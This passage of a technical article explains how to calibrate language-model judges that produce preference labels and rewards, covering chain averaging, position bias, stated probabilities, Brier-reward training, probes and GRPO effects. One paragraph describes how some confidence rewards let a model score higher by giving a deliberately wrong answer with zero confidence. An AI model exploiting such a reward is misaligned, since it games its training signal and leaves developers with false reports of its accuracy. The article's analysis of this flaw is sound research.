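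They suspect that random sampling produces worse reasoning. In one of their examples, a chain sampled at temperature 1.0 praised a summary for mentioning a diagnosis that appeared only in the other summary. But they compared averaged random chains only with a greedy chain, not with a single random chain, so the loss may come entirely from the temperature. Their test also suited soft labels poorly, because it rounded every average to a verdict and included only summaries for which the human rater had expressed high confidence. Averaging should help most on close comparisons, which this filter probably removed.

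Li and colleagues used the share of chains favoring a response as the judge's probability and compared it with their persona votes. Going from 10 chains to 30 lowered the expected calibration error only from 0.140 to 0.137 for the model Gemma-2-9B and from 0.217 to 0.208 for Qwen-2.5-7B.

More chains helped so little because sampling noise was only a small part of the error. If $p^*$ is the share of people who prefer A, and $\hat p_n$ is the share of $n$ chains that favor A, then

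$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(\hat p_n - p^*)^2\bigr] = (\bar p - p^*)^2 + \frac{\bar p\,(1-\bar p)}{n}.$$

Sampling more chains shrinks only the second term. If 95 percent of the labeler's chains favor A and 60 percent of people do, the first term is 0.1225 however many chains the developer samples. The second term is about 0.005 with ten chains.

Li and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate of both terms. For Gemma, the mean squared error fell from 0.1248 with 10 chains to 0.1217 with 30. If the whole drop came from the second term, an unlimited number of chains would lower the error only to about 0.120. The same calculation implies that Gemma's chains agreed about as often as if every comparison split them 95 to 5. For Qwen, the equivalent split is 87 to 13, and the error would level off at about 0.180. The drops are small enough to be noisy, but the conclusion would hold even if they were off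 by a fairly large amount.

Treating chains as independent is also a mistake. Suppose each chain is right 70 percent of the time and the vote is 7 to 3. If the chains' errors were independent, the odds for the majority would be $(0.7/0.3)^4$, or about 30 to 1, a probability of 0.97. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, warn that assuming independence can produce confidently wrong results even when the votes come from different models, because the models share training data, architectures and ways of failing. Chains from one labeler have even more in common than different models do.

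### Learning what a vote means

A developer with some labeled comparisons can learn how far to trust a given pattern of votes. Dadkhahi, Trabelsi and colleagues (2025), in *Distribution-Calibrated Inference Time Compute for Thinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a method for this, which they presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. The judge reasons several times about each pair and votes for A, B or a tie. If the counts are $c_A$, $c_B$ and $c_0$ out of $n$, the method computes

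$$s = \tfrac12 \log\frac{c_A+1}{c_B+1}, \qquad t = \log\frac{c_0+1}{n+1}.$$

Here $s$ measures the lead of one response over the other, and $t$ measures how common ties were. The probabilities of the three outcomes are then proportional to

$$A:\ e^{ks}, \qquad B:\ e^{-ks}, \qquad \text{tie}:\ e^{\eta + \gamma t}.$$

The three constants $k$, $\eta$ and $\gamma$ come from the labeled comparisons, which the researchers fit with a proper scoring rule for ordered outcomes.

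The odds of A against B are $\bigl((c_A+1)/(c_B+1)\bigr)^k$, so $k$ works like the inverse of a temperature. Suppose there are ten votes and no ties. With $k=1$, a 6–4 vote gives A a probability of 0.58 against B, and a 10–0 vote gives 0.92. If even unanimous votes are often wrong on the labeled data, $k$ might come out at 0.5, and the same votes would give 0.54 and 0.77. Adding 1 to each count keeps a unanimous vote from producing a probability of exactly 1.

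Dadkhahi and colleagues tested the calibrated method with Gemini 2.5 Flash on two translation tasks and six tasks from RewardBench 2. They scored verdicts by absolute error, in which reversing the right preference counts as 2 and confusing a preference with a tie counts as 1. Going from 4 to 12 chains made majority voting worse on all six RewardBench 2 tasks, while the calibrated method improved on every task. On the safety task, majority voting's error rose from 0.373 to 0.402, while the calibrated method's error fell from 0.319 to 0.285.

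Part of this advantage may come from learning how often a tie is the correct verdict in each dataset, which majority voting can't do. The researchers used the fitted probabilities only to choose a verdict. A developer could turn them into a soft label, for example by adding half the probability of a tie to A's probability, but the researchers didn't test such labels as training targets.

Fitting the tie rate matters because the rate depends heavily on the prompt. On 336 pairs of translations that people had rated as ties, 12 percent of Gemini's verdicts were ties with one prompt and 38 percent with a slightly different one. The fitted constants are therefore specific to a prompt and a model, and a developer who changes either should refit them. They also depend on who labeled the calibration set. If those labels are majority votes, the method learns to predict which answer most people chose,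 not how many disagreed.

### Using both orders

Averaging over both orders of the responses corrects position bias, which is a different error, and works well for a labeler that gives moderate probabilities. Suppose a direct labeler would give A 0.60 in the medicine pair if order had no effect, but coming first raises a response's log-odds by 0.8 and coming second lowers them by 0.8. The labeler then gives A 0.77 when A comes first and 0.40 when it comes second, for an average of 0.59.

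In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) tested a 27-billion-parameter judge that answers without written reasoning. Its accuracy fell by 5.4 points on one benchmark and 8.8 on another when they asked each question in only one order.

Averaging one reasoned verdict from each order still gives a probability close to 0, 0.5 or 1, so it is better to sample several chains, half in each order. If A wins in 80 percent of the chains when it comes first and 40 percent when it comes second, the combined share is 60 percent. This takes no more compute than sampling all the chains in one order. Dadkhahi and colleagues sampled their chains this way.

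Averaging over the two orders can't correct a labeler that mostly responds to position. Lee and colleagues found that their smallest labeler, PaLM 2 XS, chose the same position in both orders for 56 percent of summary pairs, almost always the second. For those pairs, the average is near 0.5 whatever the quality of the summaries. A developer should check whether the two orders each gave a moderate probability or contradicted each other before treating an average near 0.5 as a sign of a contested comparison.

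Allowing ties may reduce position bias in the verdicts themselves. On the 336 tied translations, Gemini chose the first position in 57 percent of verdicts when it had to pick a winner. When it could declare a tie, it chose the first position in 52 percent of the verdicts that weren't ties. The model qwen3-next-80b also became more balanced, but it declared a tie in only 5 percent of verdicts, and its original bias was small enough that the change could be noise.

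### Asking for a number

The labeler can also end its reasoning by stating the probability that A is better, so that the label can reflect any doubt in that reasoning. Li and colleagues compared this with other ways to get a probability, including training a judge to state better ones. The table shows squared error against the persona votes and expected calibration error, and lower is better for both.

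| Method | Gemma, squared error | Gemma, calibration error | Qwen, squared error | Qwen, calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of 30 chains | 0.122 | 0.137 | 0.184 | 0.208 |
| Token probability | 0.116 | 0.129 | 0.178 | 0.210 |
| Stated without reasoning | 0.126 | 0.118 | 0.182 | 0.185 |
| Stated after reasoning | 0.107 | 0.087 | 0.157 | 0.169 |
| Token probability, temperature-scaled | 0.084 | 0.083 | 0.117 | 0.153 |
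| Stated after training with a Brier reward | 0.076 | 0.088 | 0.089 | 0.102 |

A probability stated after one chain of reasoning was better on every measure than the share of 30 chains that favored a response. It was also better than a probability stated without reasoning, so reasoning can improve a judge's probabilities if the judge can state them. This agrees with what Yoon and colleagues found for reasoning models in general.

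Squared error is a better guide than calibration error for contested comparisons, because Li and colleagues computed calibration error after reducing each set of votes to its majority. When votes split 60–40 for A, the majority is always A, so a judge that correctly stated 0.60 would look underconfident.

Other judges state their confidence less well. Dadkhahi and colleagues report that when they asked their model for a confidence score, it was almost always highly confident. Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Judges*, tested reasoning judges on about 10,000 comparisons with real human preferences. The table shows the expected calibration error for three of their judges. (The probe here estimates whether the judge's verdict is right.)

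| Method | Llama 8B | Llama 70B | Qwen 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.166 | 0.121 | 0.194 |
| Share of ten chains | 0.155 | 0.226 | 0.083 |
| Probe | 0.093 | 0.047 | 0.077 |

Stated confidence was much better than counting chains for Llama 70B and much worse for Qwen 32B. The difference may come from the answer format rather than the models. The Llama judges named a winner, while the Qwen judges scored each response and the higher score won. Scoring may have let Qwen's chains disagree more often on close pairs. Neither method is a safe default, so a developer should test both on the labeler and prompt that will produce the training data.

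### Training the judge to state a probability

Li and colleagues also trained judges to state better probabilities, using reinforcement learning with a reward based on the Brier score. If the judge states $p$ for a response, and $y$ is 1 when the annotator prefers that response and 0 otherwise, the reward is

$$1 - (p-y)^2.$$

An answer without a readable probability earns no reward. Each comparison needs only one annotator's vote, because the rule is strictly proper. If 60 percent of annotators prefer A, a judge earns 0.76 on average by stating 0.60 for A, 0.75 by stating 0.50, and 0.61 by stating 0.99. The reward therefore strongly discourages false certainty but gives the judge little incentive to distinguish an even split from a 60–40 one, so learning that distinction probably takes many comparisons.

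The number of different comparisons mattered. The researchers trained one set of judges by reinforcement learning on 50,000 prompts with one vote each, and another by ordinary fine-tuning on 5,000 prompts with ten votes each, so both sets used 50,000 votes. The first set did better. Reinforcement learning on the 5,000 prompts with averaged votes also did worse than on the 50,000 prompts with single votes, so the variety of prompts seems to explain at least part of the advantage. A logarithmic reward did worse than the Brier reward. Li and colleagues think its very large penalties for confident mistakes made training less stable.

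Training also made the judges less sensitive to the order of the responses. Before training, Qwen's stated verdict after reasoning changed with the order for 36 percent of pairs. After training with the Brier reward, the share fell to 10 percent. The training data contained every pair in both orders, which probably explains much of the improvement.

Temperature scaling achieves a good part of the same benefit with far less effort, since it fits only one number. For Gemma, its calibration error was slightly lower than the trained judge's. Measured by squared error, it provided about four-fifths of the trained judge's improvement over raw token probabilities for Gemma and two-thirds for Qwen. But temperature scaling never changes which response has the higher probability, while training raised agreement with the majority from 81 to 87 percent for Gemma and from 74 to 86 percent for Qwen. Temperature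 scaling also needs a token probability that varies with the strength of the preference, and the probability barely varies when the token is read after a chain of reasoning.

Gemini 2.5 Flash supplied the votes in this experiment by playing seven personas, including a safety advocate, a champion of concise answers and an everyday user. The everyday user's vote counted four times as much as each of the others. The judges therefore learned how Gemini's answers vary across these personas. Different personas or weights would change the correct probability for the medicine pair, much as different principles would in Constitutional AI.

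Li and colleagues tested the judges against people, but not on the probability for each pair. On 1,000 comparisons, each labeled by three people, the trained Gemma judge matched the majority 73 percent of the time, compared with a published 66 percent for GPT-4. On 900 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between chatbot responses, the trained judges better predicted how often one model beat another. A judge could do well on both tests without identifying the pairs on which people disagree. *Distributional LLM-as-a-Judge* comes closer to the goal by training judges directly to match the distribution of human evaluations.

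The form of the question also matters during training. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that some rewards favor deliberate mistakes when a judge must give both an answer and its confidence in that answer. If the reward is minus the squared error of the stated confidence, a model that is 60 percent sure of its answer and says so earns −0.24 on average, but it can earn 0 by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating zero confidence. Adding a reward of 1 for a correct answer fixes this, because the honest answer then earns 0.36 on average. Weighting the squared error too heavily brings the problem back.

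Tan and colleagues studied questions with definite answers, but the argument also applies to labelers. If a labeler picks a winner and states its confidence in that choice, picking A with confidence 0.6 earns the same Brier reward as picking B with confidence 0.4. An unreadable verdict that counts as wrong could earn more than either. Li and colleagues avoid both problems by asking for the probability that one particular response is better and giving unreadable answers the lowest reward.

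### Reading the probability from inside the model

A developer can estimate a judge's reliability by training a probe on its internal activations, instead of changing what it writes. Radharapu and colleagues first asked each judge to reason and express its uncertainty in words. They then took the activations at the last token and trained the probe with a Brier loss to predict whether the verdict was right. On human preferences, the probe had a calibration error of 0.047 for Llama 70B and needed about a tenth of the computation of sampling ten chains. The judge's activations evidently still contain information about its reliability after it has committed to a verdict.

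This approach suits preference labeling because "right" can mean matching one person's vote. A probe that gives 0.60 to a group of verdicts is then calibrated if people agreed with 60 percent of them. A probe could also have no calibration error by always outputting the judge's average rate of agreement with people, but then it couldn't identify contested pairs. Radharapu and colleagues found that verdicts with high probe confidence were more accurate, so their probes did more than repeat an average.

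The probes didn't transfer well to easier comparisons. On RewardBench, the probe for Qwen 32B had a calibration error of 0.106, compared with 0.035 for the share of ten chains. The probe had been trained on harder data, where the judge was wrong more often, so its probabilities were too low on comparisons the judge usually got right. The dangerous-dose pair is also easy, so a probe might give it too low a probability.

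A developer can also do without written reasoning and read the probability directly, which made GPT-4o's probabilities closer to human preferences in the experiments by Wang and colleagues. Agnihotri and Kapoor go further and replace the usual token probabilities with a trained output layer. Their model, from the company FuturixAI, reads a question and up to 255 possible answers and returns a probability for each without writing any text. They average the result over both orders of the answers, then adjust it with two constants fitted on 1,024 labeled responses:

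$$r = \sigma\!\left(a \log\frac{p}{1-p} + b\right).$$

This is temperature scaling with an added shift. The constant $a$ stretches or compresses the log-odds, and $b$ corrects a general tendency to output "correct" too often or too rarely.

The judge supplied rewards for training a small assistant on mathematics problems. It estimated the probability that each solution had reached the right answer, without seeing the answer key. Its calibration error on the assistant's solutions was 0.074. A second judge, with the same base model and the same adjustments, took its estimates from ordinary token probabilities and had an error of 0.141.

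Neither judge in this experiment wrote any reasoning, so the result compares two ways to read a model and doesn't show whether removing reasoning improves calibration. The judge with the larger error wasn't overconfident on the whole, since it underestimated how likely solutions were to be correct. Each solution was either right or wrong, so the judges never had to use 0.60 to represent a 60–40 split among people.

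The better-calibrated judge didn't clearly produce a better assistant. The assistant solved 72.2 percent of test problems before training, 75.5 percent after training with the ordinary judge and 76.8 percent after training with the new one. The difference between the last two scores has a 95 percent interval of −0.5 to 3.1 points, and each of those scores comes from a single training run. On two benchmarks of preference pairs, an ordinary reward model trained on 26 million comparisons gave better probabilities than either judge. On one of them, its Brier score was 0.079, compared with 0.160 for the new judge. Agnihotri and Kapoor work for the company that built the model, but they report these limits.

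### When the verdict is the reward

In many newer systems, the judge rewards the assistant directly during reinforcement learning, with no separate reward model. Agnihotri and Kapoor describe three examples from Chinese companies. DeepSeek-V4 acts as its own judge and writes evaluations based on a rubric (a list of criteria). Kimi K2 compares its own responses in pairs. Kimi K3 uses a judge that writes a rubric and then ranks responses in a tournament of paired comparisons. According to Agnihotri and Kapoor, none of the three technical reports states whether the judge's scores are calibrated, and the Kimi K2 report lists better handling of calibrated uncertainty as future work.

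One good reason to drop the reward model is that it learns from the starting assistant's responses and becomes less reliable as the assistant changes. Lee and colleagues tested using a labeler's ratings directly as the reward. The labeler rated each response from 1 to 10, and the reward was the average rating weighted by the probability of each number, which kept some of the labeler's uncertainty. People preferred the resulting summaries 60 percent of the time (56 percent after correcting for length) over those from an assistant trained with a reward model on labels from a labeler of the same size. The labeler gave these ratings without writing out any reasoning. After a chain of thought, nearly all the probability would likely fall on one number.

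Without a reward model, an overconfident label does less damage in one respect. Suppose a response's reward is its probability of beating the other response in the pair. The reward gap between A and B is then $2q-1$, where $q$ is the label for A, so it cannot exceed 1. If the KL penalty has strength β = 0.5, a label of 0.60 multiplies the assistant's odds of writing A rather than B by 1.5, and a label of 0.99 multiplies them by 7. With a reward model that fits the labels exactly, those factors are 2.25 and 9,801. But the bound offers little protection when β is very small, such as the 0.001 that Agnihotri and Kapoor used.

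Random verdicts can also average out over training steps instead of over a dataset. Suppose the assistant writes A and B once each, and the judge samples one reasoning chain and gives the winner 1 and the loser 0. If 60 percent of chains favor A, its reward is 0.5 above the pair's average 60 percent of the time and 0.5 below it the other 40 percent, so the average push toward A is 0.1. A calibrated judge that gives 0.60 and 0.40 produces the same average push with much less noise. If every chain favors A, the push is 0.5.

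Standard GRPO changes this result because it divides by the standard deviation, which turns the calibrated rewards into a full push of 1 toward A every time. The random verdicts also produce full pushes, but 40 percent of them favor B, so the average push toward A is 0.2. A well-calibrated probability can therefore have a more extreme effect than a series of overconfident verdicts. To benefit from calibration, a developer has to leave out the division, as Agnihotri and Kapoor did. A ranking from a tournament of two-way verdicts loses the strength of each preference even earlier, because a narrow win counts the same as a clear one.

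A bias that appears in nearly every chain doesn't average out in either kind of system. For example, a judge that always prefers confident medical advice will reward it at every step, and the assistant will produce more of it. The judge then evaluates responses that may look less and less like the ones the developer used to check its calibration.

Agnihotri and Kapoor measured this by comparing the judge's probabilities with the answer key throughout training. On their full set of problems, the average reward stayed 4 to 6 points below the assistant's true accuracy for all 100 steps. When they trained only on problems that the assistant usually failed, the same judge became overconfident, giving an average probability of 28 percent to solutions that were correct 17 percent of the time. They suggest refitting the two constants on about a hundred labeled solutions to hard problems. Contested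 comparisons have no answer key, so a similar check would need new human votes on the assistant's responses as training proceeds.
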